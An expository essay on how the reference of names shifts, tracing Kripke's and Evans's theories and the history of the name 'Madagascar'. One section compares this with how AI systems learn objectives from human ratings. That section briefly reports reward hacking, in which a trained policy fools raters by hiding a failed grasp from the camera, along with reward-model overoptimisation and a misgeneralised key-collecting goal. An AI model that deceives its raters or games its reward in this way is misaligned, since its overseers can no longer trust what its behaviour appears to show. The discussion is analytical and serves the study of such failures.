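# How reference shifts toward a dominant causal source, in names and in learned objectives

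## What does it take for a name or a learned objective to refer to something?

Reference is the relation between a representation, such as a word, and the thing it is about. The name "Kyoto" refers to a city in Japan, and that city is the name's referent. Metasemantics is the branch of philosophy that studies why words refer to what they do, for example why "Kyoto" refers to that city rather than another. The same question arises for other representations, including maps, thoughts and perhaps the internal states of computer systems.

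A name's referent can change without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and now names an island, and in 1973 the philosopher Gareth Evans used this case to argue that a theory of names must allow for such shifts. People who train AI systems face a problem that looks similar. They train a system on human judgements that imperfectly match what they want it to pursue, and it may end up pursuing something else. Whether the similarity goes deeper depends on how names come to refer and how systems come to have objectives.

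### The description theory

For much of the twentieth century, the usual answer was that a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions speakers associate with it. Philosophers trace this description theory to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, although scholars dispute whether either man held it in quite this form (Raatikainen, *Theories of Reference*). In the classical version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) describes it, the speaker must think of the bearer as the only thing with some feature, and the bearer must in fact be the only thing with that feature. One person may think of David Cameron as the prime minister who called the Brexit referendum, while Samantha Cameron thinks of him as her husband, and both descriptions pick out the same man.

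The theory is attractive partly because when a listener asks "Which Boris do you mean?", the speaker answers with a description, and that seems to be enough to identify him. Descriptions would also explain how people can talk about Cicero, whom nobody alive has met.

A single description is a fragile support, since the speaker may have that one fact wrong. In the late 1950s John Searle and Peter Strawson therefore proposed a cluster of descriptions, of which the bearer need satisfy only enough. Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, the text of lectures he gave in 1970, restates the idea as a vote. List the properties φ₁ to φₙ that the speaker believes the bearer to have, and give each a weight w according to its importance. If "most of the weight" means more than half, the referent is the one object y for which

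w₁φ₁(y) + … + wₙφₙ(y) > ½(w₁ + … + wₙ),

where φ(y) is 1 if y has the property and 0 if it does not. If no single object wins the vote, the name has no referent.

Kripke's best-known objection to the description theory concerns the logician Kurt Gödel. Many people know only one thing about Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man named Schmidt actually did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. On the description theory, these people refer to Schmidt when they say "Gödel", because Schmidt is the man who fits the description. Kripke holds that they refer to Gödel and believe something false about him. Weighting the properties differently does not help, because these speakers associate only one property with the name.

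Not everyone shares this judgement about an imagined case. When researchers presented the story to members of the public, opinion was divided, and East Asian respondents chose Schmidt more often than Western ones did. Kripke's everyday examples are stronger evidence. Many people believe that Columbus was the first European to reach America, but it would be odd to conclude that they are really talking about some Norseman. Ignorance is as much a problem for the description theory as error is. Someone who can say only that Richard Feynman was "a physicist or something" has no description that singles him out, but can still use his name to ask who he was.

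A defender of fit could propose a better description, such as that "Gödel" refers to the man to whom people commonly attribute the theorem. But people make that attribution by using the name "Gödel", so the explanation would be circular if everyone fixed the name's referent this way. Strawson suggested that one speaker may rely on another, as in "the man Jones calls 'Cicero'". Kripke objects that speakers may misremember where they learned a name. A speaker might learn "Cicero" from Smith, as the name of a Roman orator, but later believe it came from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. The speaker would still refer to the orator, because reference depends on where the name actually came from, whatever the speaker believes about its source.

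### Kripke's causal picture

Kripke builds his own proposal on that thought. Someone introduces a name, usually by pointing to the object and sometimes by describing it. For example, parents name a baby and talk about the child to their friends, who talk to other people, and the name passes from speaker to speaker along a causal chain. A person at the far end refers to that child because the chain leads back to the child, even if they know next to nothing about the child and have forgotten who mentioned the name.

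When learning a name, a new speaker must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition, even though the aardvark's name is still causally connected to the emperor. Raatikainen, following the philosopher Michael Devitt, stresses that speakers need this intention only when they learn the name, and can later use it without thinking about where it came from. He also warns against the common misreading of "causal" on which a name refers to whatever prompts a particular utterance. If a friend's question causes someone to say "Aristotle", the name still refers to Aristotle.

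Fitting a description can still determine what a name refers to when the name is first introduced. The London police could introduce "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever had committed a certain series of murders, and Urbain Le Verrier may have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, as the planet that was disturbing the orbits of others. People who pick up such a name later need not know the description.

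Kripke called this a better picture but declined to call it a theory, partly because a chain is not enough for reference. A chain may lead from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, yet children who use the name probably do not refer to him. Changes in reference are also hard to explain, because a name's introduction is a past event that nothing speakers do later can alter. Devitt's *Reference* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) lists change of reference among the things a causal theory still has to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on names gives a strict reading of Kripke's account, on which a name's reference cannot change because a new bearer means a new name with its own introduction.

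Kripke briefly discusses Evans's Madagascar example in an addendum to *Naming and Necessity*. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, Evans wanted a theory on which "Madagascar" names the island and "Gödel" does not name Schmidt. He kept the causal element but took a name to refer to its dominant source, the object that counts for most among the causes of what speakers associate with the name.

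### How ratings become an objective

An AI system acquires an objective from a training signal, the labels, ratings or rewards it learns from. In the simplest case, doctors label thousands of scans as showing a tumour or not, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the system until its outputs match the labels. The algorithm gets information about tumours only through the scans and labels, so the system learns to respond to whatever in the scans predicts the label.

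Requests to a chatbot seldom have one right answer that a person could write as a label, so developers often use ratings instead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) bases its analysis on such a system, a large network trained on broad data and then fine-tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In the usual form of that second stage, the system produces two answers to the same request and a human rater picks the better one. Raters do this many thousands of times. The developers then fit a separate network, the reward model, to the recorded choices. It takes an answer and returns a score r. A common assumption is that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

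P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Fitting means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. The developers then return to the original system, now called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human is involved for most of these answers. The reward model stands in for the raters, much as the raters stood in for the designers.

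Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 70 per cent of the time. The formula then scores the longer answer about 0.85 higher, because ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The policy now earns reward for length as well as for the accuracy the designers wanted. Random slips by individual raters tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a shared habit stays in the data however much the developers collect. Such a habit is a rater error, meaning a systematic difference between what raters reward and what designers want.

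The intended target is what the designers want the system to pursue. The signal can diverge from this target at more than one point. Human raters can reward behaviour the designers don't want, as in a 2017 experiment that Ngo and colleagues recount. Researchers used human feedback to train a policy to grab a ball with a claw, but the policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball. This looked like a successful grasp to the raters, so they rewarded it. The reward model can also diverge from the raters' judgements. In other experiments, language models produced text that scored very highly under the reward model but that human raters thought was poor.

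An agent can also learn the wrong goal from accurate rewards. Ngo and colleagues describe a toy environment in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. In training there were more boxes than keys, so gathering keys was a good strategy. In testing there were more keys than boxes, and the agent still competently gathered keys, though most were no use for opening boxes. Collecting keys was a proxy that matched the intended goal in training but not in testing.

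Ngo and colleagues say a policy has internally represented goals only if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They leave open how far existing systems without an explicit planning component do this. "Learned objective" is a broader term. It means what a trained system in fact pursues, as shown by its behaviour across situations, so the key-gathering agent has one whether or not it makes any predictions.

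### The comparison and two differences

Evans's idea about names suggests a hypothesis about training. If a name refers to whatever dominates its causal input, then perhaps a learned objective targets whatever dominates its training signal. In the claw example, a good rating could result from a real grasp or from the look of a grasp from the camera's position. On this hypothesis, the policy's objective concerns whichever of these properties did more to produce the ratings. But "did more" is vague. It could mean that the property was present in most of the highly rated attempts, or that it explains most of the difference between high and low ratings, and these criteria can give different answers. The hypothesis also presupposes that training history can determine what an AI system represents, which is disputed.

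A name stands for an object, while an objective concerns a property that the system works to bring about. This difference matters because objects are easier to tell apart as causes than properties are. An island and a stretch of mainland are separate places, so one can ask which of them a traveller's report came from. A real grasp and the look of a grasp usually occur in the same event, and the real grasp earns its good rating through how it looks. Causal theories have been extended beyond single objects. As Devitt explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke and Hilary Putnam applied the account to words such as "gold", which refers to everything with the same internal structure as the samples used to introduce the word. Gold's atomic number settles what counts as the same substance, but it is doubtful that helpfulness has anything comparable. The word "gold" also applies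 to metal that already exists, while an objective guides a system towards outcomes that do not yet exist, some of them quite unlike anything in its training.

Names also differ from learned objectives because speakers intend to keep a name's reference, while a training process has no intentions. In Kripke's picture, someone whose only belief about Gödel is false can still refer to him because they intend to use the name as the people they got it from did. An algorithm that pushes a policy towards higher scores doesn't take over the designers' target in this way. The designers' wishes reach the system through the data and rewards they choose, along with any errors the raters made. If this is right, a learned objective lacks a protection that names have, and its reference should be easier to shift.

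It is debatable how much speakers' intentions protect a name's reference from shifting. Raatikainen tentatively suggests that a speaker can borrow a name without specifically intending to preserve its reference. It may be enough that the speaker has not decided to use the name in a new way and roughly understands how names work. A training process trivially meets the first requirement because it makes no such decisions, but it fails the second because it understands nothing about names.

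What an AI system's words refer to is a separate question from what its objective refers to. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) that a word's reference depends on its history in a speech community, so a language model's lack of beliefs and experiences doesn't prevent its words from referring. A chatbot's word "helpful" could then refer to helpfulness because the chatbot inherited the word from human speakers, even if training gave it an objective that refers to something else.

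## How did "Madagascar" become the name of the island?

Evans found his example in Isaac Taylor's *Names and Their History* (1898), a handbook of place names. He quotes Taylor as saying that the thirteenth-century Venetian traveller Marco Polo misunderstood a hearsay report from Malay or Arab sailors, and that "a corrupt form of the name of a portion of the African mainland" passed to the island off the coast as a result. In Kripke's simpler summary, "Madagascar" was a native name for a part of Africa, and Polo applied it to an island, wrongly thinking that he was following native usage.

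### The argument against the causal theory

To test Kripke's picture, Evans first had to turn it into a definite theory, which Noonan quotes in *The Problem of Reference Change*. On this theory, a speaker's use of a name refers to an object if a causal chain of "reference-preserving links" leads back from that use to an occasion when the object acquired the name, whether through explicit naming or through a nickname gradually sticking. A link counts only if the learner intends, as Kripke requires, to keep the name's reference. The label "reference-preserving" is slightly misleading, because learners can intend to keep the reference and fail, and Evans's argument depends on such cases.

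The argument runs as follows:

1. Speakers first used "Madagascar", or an earlier form of it, for part of the African mainland.
2. An unbroken causal chain connects that use with the use of today's speakers.
3. At every link, the person learning the name intended to use it for whatever their source used it for.
4. If all this is true, the causal theory implies that "Madagascar" still refers to part of the mainland.
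5. In fact, "Madagascar" refers to the island.
6. So the causal theory is false.

In *The Vagaries of Reference*, Michaelson (2022) defends a causal theory but accepts that a more general version of this argument is valid, so he has to find a false premise.

A causal theorist would find it hard to insist that the name still refers to the mainland. *Proper name change* (1998) explains that the theory implies Polo himself was referring to the mainland, and that present-day speakers do so because they got the name from him. Anyone who says that Madagascar is an island would then be saying something false about a stretch of the African coast. Kripke's Gödel case shows why it is appealing to allow for such error, but the causal theory puts no limit on it. However often speakers visit the island, and however much they come to believe about it, the theory implies that those beliefs are errors about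 the mainland.

Evans thought the theory went wrong by separating the process that gives a word its meaning from the process that preserves it. He thought there is only one kind of process, which operates all the time, so later use can change what a word means as well as sustain it. When the meaning changes without anyone intending to start a new practice, "the causal chain would then lead back too far".

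He also gave a hypothetical case. Two mothers name their babies, and someone then swaps the babies by mistake. One mother takes home the other's child and calls him "Jack", the name she gave her own. His friends, teachers and employers pick up the name, each meaning to use it as the others do. If they traced the name back to its introduction, they would arrive at a different man, whom everyone knows by another name. But when they say "Jack", they surely refer to the man who has answered to that name all his life.

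Evans concluded from these cases only that "the causal theory unamended is not adequate" (quoted in the University of Washington notes), which leaves room for an amended version.

### What Polo was describing

In Henry Yule's translation, *The Book of Ser Marco Polo*, the chapter on "Madeigascar" describes an island about a thousand miles from Socotra and 4,000 miles round, whose people are Muslims governed by four elders. *Madagascar avant Madagascar* (Altomare, 2014) quotes a French version, which adds that the place has more elephants than any other country and that the inhabitants eat no meat except camel.

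This is a poor description of Madagascar. As Yule pointed out, the island has no elephants, camels, lions or leopards. The camels suggest Mogadishu, a port in what is now Somalia, where the fourteenth-century traveller Ibn Battuta reported that people slaughtered several hundred a day. Yule concluded that Polo had mixed up reports of two places, but still thought Polo was the first writer to speak "unambiguously" of Madagascar.

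In *Notes on Marco Polo*, the French scholar Paul Pelliot argues that the whole chapter is about Mogadishu. Polo never saw the place and was repeating what people had told him on his voyage from India to Hormuz. He puts it between Socotra and Zanzibar, which fits Mogadishu but not Madagascar. Arabic writers of Polo's time knew about Madagascar but used quite different names for it.

Pelliot's best evidence comes from the manuscripts. Polo's original is lost, and the surviving copies disagree about the name. An important French manuscript has "Madeigascar" in the chapter but "Mogelasio" in its list of chapters, while another manuscript has "Mogdaxo". Others have forms such as "Magastar" and "Machdoscastar", which look like stages in a gradual corruption. Pelliot reconstructs Polo's own spelling as "Mogedascio", an Italian rendering of Mogadishu. Swapping the *g* and *d* turns "Mogeda-" into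 something close to "Madega-", and a copyist could misread the ending "-scio" as "-scar". The name "Madagascar" began as a series of copying errors, so no one in Africa needed to have used it.

Pelliot suggests that Polo called a mainland port an island because he misunderstood the Arabic word *jazirah*, which can mean either an island or a peninsula. Polo makes the same mistake about Zanzibar, which he describes as an island about 2,000 miles round. That is far too large for the real island, and commentators agree that he meant a stretch of the mainland. He seems to have thought of the kingdoms along the East African coast as separate islands. People expected the name to refer to an island rather than a town, and whether that matters to its later history is a question about the kinds of thing a name can refer to.

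Not everyone accepted this account. Alfred Grandidier, who had explored Madagascar, proposed in 1892 that "Madeigascar" was a corruption of Mogadishu's name, but he knew no Arabic and few scholars followed him. Henri Cordier, who added notes to Yule's edition, saw no reason to give up Yule's theory of a mixture. Gabriel Ferrand, a former French agent on the island, held that Polo really meant Madagascar. He thought the name was Arabic for the country of the Malagasy, the island's people, and later proposed the form "Madagas-bar", on the model of "Zanzibar" and "Malabar".

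Pelliot objects that no Arabic text contains "Madagas-bar" and that Ferrand made it up. Ferrand also had to treat "Mogelasio" and "Madeigascar" as names of two different places, although one manuscript uses both as titles for the same chapter. The manuscript with "Mogdaxo" makes that very hard to believe. Polo's distances are often fanciful even for places he had visited, so the distance he gives from Socotra is weak evidence for the island. Pelliot's argument is stronger, and Altomare reports that editors now agree on Mogadishu.

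### How the name reached the island

Polo's imaginary island soon appeared on maps. In 1492 the Nuremberg geographer Martin Behaim made a globe that shows an island called "Madagascar" off East Africa, near another called Zanzibar. According to an inscription beside it (translated in Ravenstein's *Africa*, 1908), ships from India reach the island in about twenty days but take three months to return against the current. Behaim credits this to Marco Polo and cites the chapter. Francesco Rosselli drew a similar island on a world map the following year. No European sailor had yet reached the real island, and the outlines on both the globe and the map were invented.

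Portuguese sailors first sighted the real island in 1500. *La découverte de Madagascar par les Portugais au XVIe siècle* gives the date as probably 10 August, the feast of Saint Lawrence, so the sailors called it São Lourenço, the Isle of Saint Lawrence. Michaelson thinks their maps probably already showed a large island marked "Madagascar" off the African coast, but the sailors did not take the name from the maps. The Cantino map of about 1502, which Altomare identifies as the earliest to show the island's real shape, also used a different name, "Comorbimam", apparently from a name in use in the Indian Ocean.

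For a while, Europeans used the name from Polo's book for an imaginary island and called the real one by other names. Altomare credits Giovanni Battista Ramusio with connecting the two. Ramusio was a Venetian editor who published Polo's book in a collection of travels in the mid-sixteenth century, and he headed the chapter as being about the great island of "Magastar", now called San Lorenzo. He also mentioned an old map, supposedly copied from one that Polo or his father had used, on which he recognised the same island. Altomare takes this to be the monk Fra Mauro's world map of 1459. The large island on that map is labelled "Diab", so Ramusio seems to have read Polo's name into it.

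Ramusio may not have been the first to identify Madagascar with San Lourenço. A review of James Sibree's book *The Great African Island* mentions a Portuguese sea chart from the first decade of the sixteenth century that gives the island three names: Komortina, Madagascar and San Lourenço. If that date is right, a mapmaker made the connection some forty years before Ramusio did. Pelliot says only that the mistaken use goes back at least to Ramusio's time.

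In a legend on his 1569 map, Gerardus Mercator explicitly equated Polo's Madagascar with Saint Lawrence, and both with Menouthias, an island in Ptolemy's ancient geography. The Portuguese chronicler Diogo do Couto, whom Altomare quotes, wrote that "the moderns" called the island Madagascar, the Portuguese called it Saint Lawrence, and its own inhabitants called it Ubuque.

John Burgess, who traces the history behind Evans's example in *Madagascar revisited* (2014), places the decisive shift in the sixteenth century. An older explanation puts it in the seventeenth, when travellers found people in the south-east of the island whom they called "Matacasi" or "Madegache". These names may have reminded the travellers of Polo's name, which might have helped it to stick. But they cannot be how the island got the name, because "Madagascar" was on maps of the island well before then. The travellers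 themselves described it as a geographers' name that was unknown in the country.

### What survives of the argument

Polo wrote about Mogadishu, under a recognisable version of its name, but was wrong about what sort of place it was. Kripke's summary is therefore wrong, because Polo did not apply a mainland name to Madagascar, an island he may never have heard of. Taylor's sentence is closer to the truth because it mentions a corrupt form of a mainland name, but it still attributes the transfer to Polo's misunderstanding.

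The premise that the name once belonged to somewhere on the mainland holds up, provided that "Madagascar" counts as a later form of "Mogadishu". A causal theorist can't easily object that the words are too different and that the copyists accidentally created a new name. As Michaelson explains, the theory allows spelling and pronunciation to change as long as the chain stays unbroken. His parents have a dog called Randy, and if a typing error made the dog famous as "Candy", people who used that name would still be talking about Randy. Identical spelling is also an unreliable guide to whether names are the same. Sainsbury (2015) notes that David Hume and David Kaplan in one sense have the same name, though nobody would infer from this that they were born in the same century.

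The corrected history makes the causal theory's consequence look even stranger. If reference always followed the causal chain back to its start, "Madagascar" would refer to a Somali port that still exists and is still called Mogadishu.

There is also good evidence that people meant to keep the name's reference. Behaim cited Polo's chapter, and Ramusio thought he was telling readers where Polo's island was. Some copyists may have just been reproducing letters, but that need not break the chain, because a reader of the copy could still intend to use the name for the place Polo meant. Ramusio's case is more complicated because he wanted both to use "Magastar" as Polo had and to talk about the island the Portuguese had found, and he didn't realise that these were different places. Theories of names differ on what happens when two such intentions conflict.

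The example depends on Pelliot being broadly right about Polo. If Yule was right, the name was attached to a confused mix of two places from the start, and its later history is less a change of referent than a clearing up of that confusion. If Ferrand was right, the name always belonged to the island and there was no shift at all. Evans's argument would still hold, because it needs only one good case and the swapped babies would do. There are also real cases outside geography. Noonan recalls the philosopher Michael Dummett's example of the German card game now called "Tarock", which is not the one Germans used to play under that name with a Tarot pack. Dummett thought the change could well have been accidental.

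No single mistake in this history moved the name from Mogadishu to the island. A causal theorist can say that "Madagascar" on Behaim's globe still referred to Mogadishu and that Behaim had drawn the town as an island in the wrong place. On Mercator's map, less than eighty years later, the name refers to the real island. In between, some people knew that island only as Saint Lawrence, others knew "Madagascar" only from Polo, and a few knew both names and thought they named the same place. Michaelson admits that it isn't clear who first had the island in mind and called it "Madagascar". For simplicity, he pretends that it was Diogo Dias, the captain who came upon the island in 1500, although Dias and his crew called it Saint Lawrence.

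## How does a dominant source fix what a name refers to?

In *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973), Evans argued that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it, whether or not that information is true. He agreed with Kripke that a name's users must be causally connected to its bearer, but disagreed about which causal connections matter.

### What a speaker denotes and what a name denotes

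Evans begins by separating two questions. The first is what a speaker denotes, or refers to, when using a name on a particular occasion, and the second is what makes an expression the name of a particular thing in a community. Someone who mistakes Anna for her sister Maria and says "Maria looks tired" may be saying something about Anna, but that doesn't make "Maria" one of Anna's names.

The description theory has two versions, according to the University of Washington notes on Evans's paper. In the first, a speaker who uses a name denotes whatever uniquely satisfies most or all of the descriptions that speaker would associate with it. In the second, the descriptions come from the beliefs of everyone in a group, and the name's bearer is the object that satisfies them. Evans thought that Kripke's examples defeated only the first version. One speaker may know too little about Feynman to describe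 him uniquely, but the second version can use descriptions from colleagues who knew plenty about him.

Evans also rejected the community version, but on other grounds. Suppose that all a community believes about Goliath is that he was the Philistine David killed. Evans denies that the community's name "Goliath" must then refer to whichever Philistine David killed. Noonan points out that another biblical passage credits Elhanan of Bethlehem with killing Goliath, and that scholars now suggest David killed a different Philistine. If they are right, people who know only the famous story are still referring to Goliath, but believe something false about him.

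### Source instead of fit

Evans found two ideas behind the description theory. He accepted the first, that a speaker who says something with a name must be aiming at something. He rejected the second, that people can have beliefs about a thing only if they have a description that is true of it alone. More exactly, the idea he attacked is that a person believes that *a* is F if and only if there is some property such that

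- the person believes that exactly one thing has the property, and that this thing is F; and
- *a* is in fact the one thing that has it.

The University of Washington notes give a counterexample. Tom thinks that Norwegians live a long time, so he believes that the oldest living European on 1 July 1999 is Norwegian. The oldest European that day is actually an Italian called Giuseppe. Both conditions hold, which would mean that Tom believes Giuseppe is Norwegian. But Tom has never heard of Giuseppe and has no beliefs about him. Tom's only connection to him is that Giuseppe fits the description.

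Reference doesn't require a uniquely fitting description either. Evans asks what makes one identical twin, and not the other, the person you love. Any description you could offer might be equally true of both. The notes suggest that the answer is causal, because you met and saw this twin and may not know that the other exists.

Evans compares reference to seeing. A person may have a visual impression that perfectly matches some distant object, but they don't see the object unless it causes the impression. He likewise thinks it absurd that our name "Aristotle" could refer to an unknown man who had no effect on our beliefs, however well that man fit them.

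Kripke could agree with this much, but Evans held that Kripke had "mislocated the causal relation". Kripke took the important link to run from the naming of an object to later uses of the name, while Evans took it to run from the object's own states and doings to the body of information that speakers associate with the name. A naming ceremony happens once, but an object can keep affecting people for as long as it lasts, because they see it, visit it and read others' reports of it, so the balance of causes behind that information can change over time.

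This is how Evans explains "Madagascar". The information Europeans first associated with the name came from Mogadishu, through Polo. After mapmakers gave the name to the real island, Europeans came to associate it with reports from people who had been there, and these eventually mattered far more than what Polo had passed on.

The theory must also count "Gödel" as a name of Gödel in Kripke's story, where Gödel stole his famous proof from Schmidt. Many people believe only one thing about Gödel, that he discovered the proof, and this is true of Schmidt instead. But the theory goes by what caused a belief, not by whom it fits. Both men helped cause this one, since Schmidt wrote the manuscript and Gödel published it as his own. The community's other beliefs help make Gödel the dominant source, because what his students and colleagues believed about his appearance, teaching and habits came from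 him, not from Schmidt.

The theory doesn't work for some names. "17" names a number, and numbers can't cause anyone to believe anything. The University of Washington notes suggest that for such names it makes more sense to trace the chain back to the act of naming, which is an event and so can be a cause.

### The conversation about Louis

Friend (2012), in *Notions of Nothing*, describes the disagreement between Kripke and Evans in terms of what speakers intend. She uses the common idea that people keep their beliefs about each individual in a kind of mental file labelled with the individual's name. For Kripke, a speaker intends to use the name as the person they learned it from did. For Evans, the speaker intends to talk about the individual that the file represents.

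These intentions usually lead to the same person, so Evans tells a story in which they don't. A man in a pub overhears people discussing someone called Louis, whom he has never heard of, and asks, "What did Louis do then?" The others are talking about Louis XIII of France, and Evans agrees with Kripke that the man is asking about that king.

Long afterwards, the man has forgotten the conversation and confusedly associates the name with a basketball player. He says something about "Louis". The causal chain from his word to Louis XIII is unbroken, and he never decided to use the name differently. But Evans denies that he is in any interesting sense talking about the king, because nothing he is now prepared to say or do connects him with that king more than with any other Louis. Evans thinks that anyone who insists the man still refers to the king is treating the ability to refer as a magic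 trick that, once passed on, cannot be lost.

Sainsbury (2025) disagrees in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, arguing that the man learned the name from people who used it for Louis XIII, that he meant to use it as they did, and that nothing stopped him from doing so. He may not know which Louis he is talking about, but people can refer to someone without knowing who it is. A detective who learns that a murdered woman's husband is called Harry can think about Harry without realising that Harry is the murderer.

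Sainsbury is convincing about the man in the pub, but his reply is weaker once the man has forgotten the conversation, because the man then has no one in mind whose usage he could mean to follow. A defender of Sainsbury could say the man still intends to use "Louis" as he used it before. It is hard to say who is right. The story concerns only one confused speaker, and Evans's theory has firmer support from cases in which a whole community's information changes.

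### Evans's conditions for a name

Evans's account of names in a community has three conditions. As the University of Washington notes present them, an expression "NN" names an object x exactly when:

1. members of some community use "NN" to refer to x;
2. this use is common knowledge among them, so that everyone knows of it and knows that the others do; and
3. in using "NN" this way they depend on that shared knowledge, rather than on knowing that x fits a description built into the name.

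The third condition separates names from descriptions. Listeners identify "the village baker" by knowing who bakes the bread, but they identify "Mr Baker" by knowing that people call him that, whatever his job is.

Causes and information enter the conditions only implicitly, through the phrase "use 'NN' to refer to x" in the first condition. Evans doesn't analyse this notion, but according to the notes he assumes that people use a name to refer to x only if x is the dominant source of the information they associate with the name. On this two-level account, the sources of people's information determine whom they are talking about, and the name belongs to x when everyone knows that they use it for x. The notes conclude that Evans, like Kripke, offers more of a picture than a theory, because terms such as "community" and "dominant source" are still vague. Friend also finds the idea of a dominant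 source obscure compared with that of a baptism, which is at least a familiar kind of event.

### Napoleon and the impostor

The theory needs the word "dominant" because most bodies of information have more than one source. In one of Evans's examples, a man mistakes another woman for a colleague's wife and comes to believe that the wife has nice legs. His belief is about the wife, though its source is the other woman. One such mistake doesn't make his other beliefs about the wife beliefs about the stranger. But if he kept making the same mistake for years, most of what he associated with the wife's name might come from the stranger. Friend roughly defines the dominant source as the individual who caused most of the most important information.

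Evans illustrates the idea with two stories about Napoleon:

- **Early impostor.** Napoleon is an unknown army officer when another man takes over his name and position. The impostor goes on to win the battles and rise to power. What we now associate with "Napoleon" comes mostly from the impostor, so Evans thinks it would be correct for us to say that Napoleon once impersonated an unknown army officer.
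- **Late impostor.** Napoleon has already risen to fame when another man takes his place near the end of his career. Most of our information comes from the original man, so we should say that someone impersonated Napoleon, who didn't fight at Waterloo.

The case of an early impostor is another problem for the causal theory. If an impostor had replaced Napoleon while he was still unknown, the theory would imply that "Napoleon" refers to the boy whose parents gave him the name in Corsica, even though that boy disappeared in obscurity and nearly everything in the history books is false of him.

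If the impostor had instead taken over halfway, perhaps just before Napoleon became emperor, one man would be the source of our information about the early campaigns and the other the source for the empire and the exile. There may then be no dominant source, and Evans's theory would give no obvious answer. That seems right, because historians who discovered such a swap might well stop using the name on its own and start writing about "the first Napoleon" and "the second".

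### How "Turnip" can change its bearer

Evans brings the parts of the theory together in a story about a village. A youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves to seek his fortune. About fifty years later, a stranger arrives and lives as a hermit over the hill. The few villagers old enough to remember the youth mistake the hermit for him and call the hermit "Turnip". Younger villagers pick up the name from them.

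For the older villagers, "Turnip" still refers to the youth. If they learned the facts, they would agree that the hermit isn't Turnip. Once they have died, everyone left will have learned "Turnip" as a name for the man over the hill. If the older villagers passed on little about the youth, the hermit will then be the dominant source of what people associate with the name, and it will have become his without anyone intending it.

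The name need not shift, however. The older villagers may have told the younger ones so much about the youth, or such important things, that he remains the dominant source. The younger villagers would then be making the same mistake as the older ones, and if they learned the facts they too would say that the man over the hill "isn't Turnip after all".

A small calculation shows how the dominant source might change. The numbers are invented, and Evans gives none. Suppose the last of the older villagers has just died, and the others associate four things with the name, each weighted by its importance to them.

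| What villagers believe about Turnip | Source | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| He was the blacksmith's son | Youth | 2 |
| He left to seek his fortune | Youth | 4 |
| He lives over the hill | Hermit | 2 |
| He keeps bees | Hermit | 1 |

The villagers think that all four are true of one man. To find an individual's share of the information, add up the weights of the beliefs that come from him and divide by the total weight:

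share(x) = (w₁s₁(x) + … + wₙsₙ(x)) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

Here s(x) is 1 if x is the source of the belief and 0 otherwise. A belief such as "Turnip came back" would need a fraction, since it depends on both the youth's departure and the hermit's arrival. The sum resembles the vote in the cluster version of the description theory, except that an object gets votes by causing the beliefs rather than by having the properties that people believe it has.

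At the start, the youth has 6 of the 9 points and is dominant. Each year the villagers learn one more thing about the hermit, with a weight of 1, so after t years the hermit's share is (3 + t)/(9 + t). The two men are level after three years, with 6 points each. After four years the hermit has 7 of 13 points, or 54 per cent, so on this measure the name refers to him. If the villagers had forgotten whose son the youth was, the hermit would have overtaken him after two years.

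Now suppose the older villagers also told everyone that Turnip owns the pasture where the village grazes its sheep. This belief matters a great deal to the villagers, so it has a weight of 12. It comes from the youth, who inherited the land, and it brings his total weight to 18. The hermit now needs more than fifteen years to overtake him. After ten years, twelve of the villagers' beliefs come from the hermit and only three from the youth, but the youth still has 58 per cent of the weight. If the hermit dies that year and people learn nothing more about him, the name never comes to refer to him.

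The second version shows why Evans rejects simple counting. On a simple count, the name would have come to refer to the hermit after one year in the first version and after two in the second, and the ownership of the pasture would have mattered no more than the bees.

### Is dominance only a matter of how people react?

The calculation works only because someone supplied the weights. Michaelson objects that Evans's theory needs a complex voting scheme, as cluster theories of description do, and that much of the causal theory's appeal was that it avoided one.

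Evans offers a way to find out which source is dominant without assigning numbers. After telling the two Napoleon stories, he remarks that the differences between them "seem to reside entirely in the differences in [our] reactions" to the discoveries. The test, then, is to tell a name's users all the facts and see what they say. The youth is the dominant source if they would say that the hermit isn't Turnip after all, and the hermit is dominant if they would say that Turnip turns out not to be the blacksmith's son.

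Noonan thinks this test undermines the theory. Evans wanted an alternative to the description theory, but descriptions can themselves mention causes, as in "the person who wrote these books" or "the person from whom our use of this name originates". A causal descriptivist holds that names refer by fitting descriptions of this kind. Noonan argues that Evans and the causal descriptivist would give the same answer in every case.

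He first considers a person who fits everything we believe about Aristotle but is causally isolated from us. Evans would deny that this person is Aristotle, while a description theory might seem forced to say that he is. But we believe that Aristotle wrote the *Nicomachean Ethics*, which is one of our most important beliefs about him, and that he is the origin of our use of his name. The case is impossible because nobody causally isolated from us could fit those descriptions.

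Noonan then imagines that one object, X, is the dominant source of a community's information, while another, Y, best fits its descriptions. A descriptivist can give some descriptions more weight than others, and can use people's reactions to decide which. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If X is the dominant source, informed users would say that X is the bearer and Y isn't.
2. If Y satisfies the dominant descriptions, informed users would say that Y is the bearer and X isn't.
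3. Users can't react in both ways at once.
4. So the dominant source and the object that satisfies the dominant descriptions are always the same.

One reply is that people's reactions are evidence of dominance but don't constitute it, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature. Friend's gloss suggests a way to measure dominance independently. One could find out which beliefs people rely on most, trace each to its source, and identify the dominant source before asking anyone how they would react. X and Y could then be different objects.

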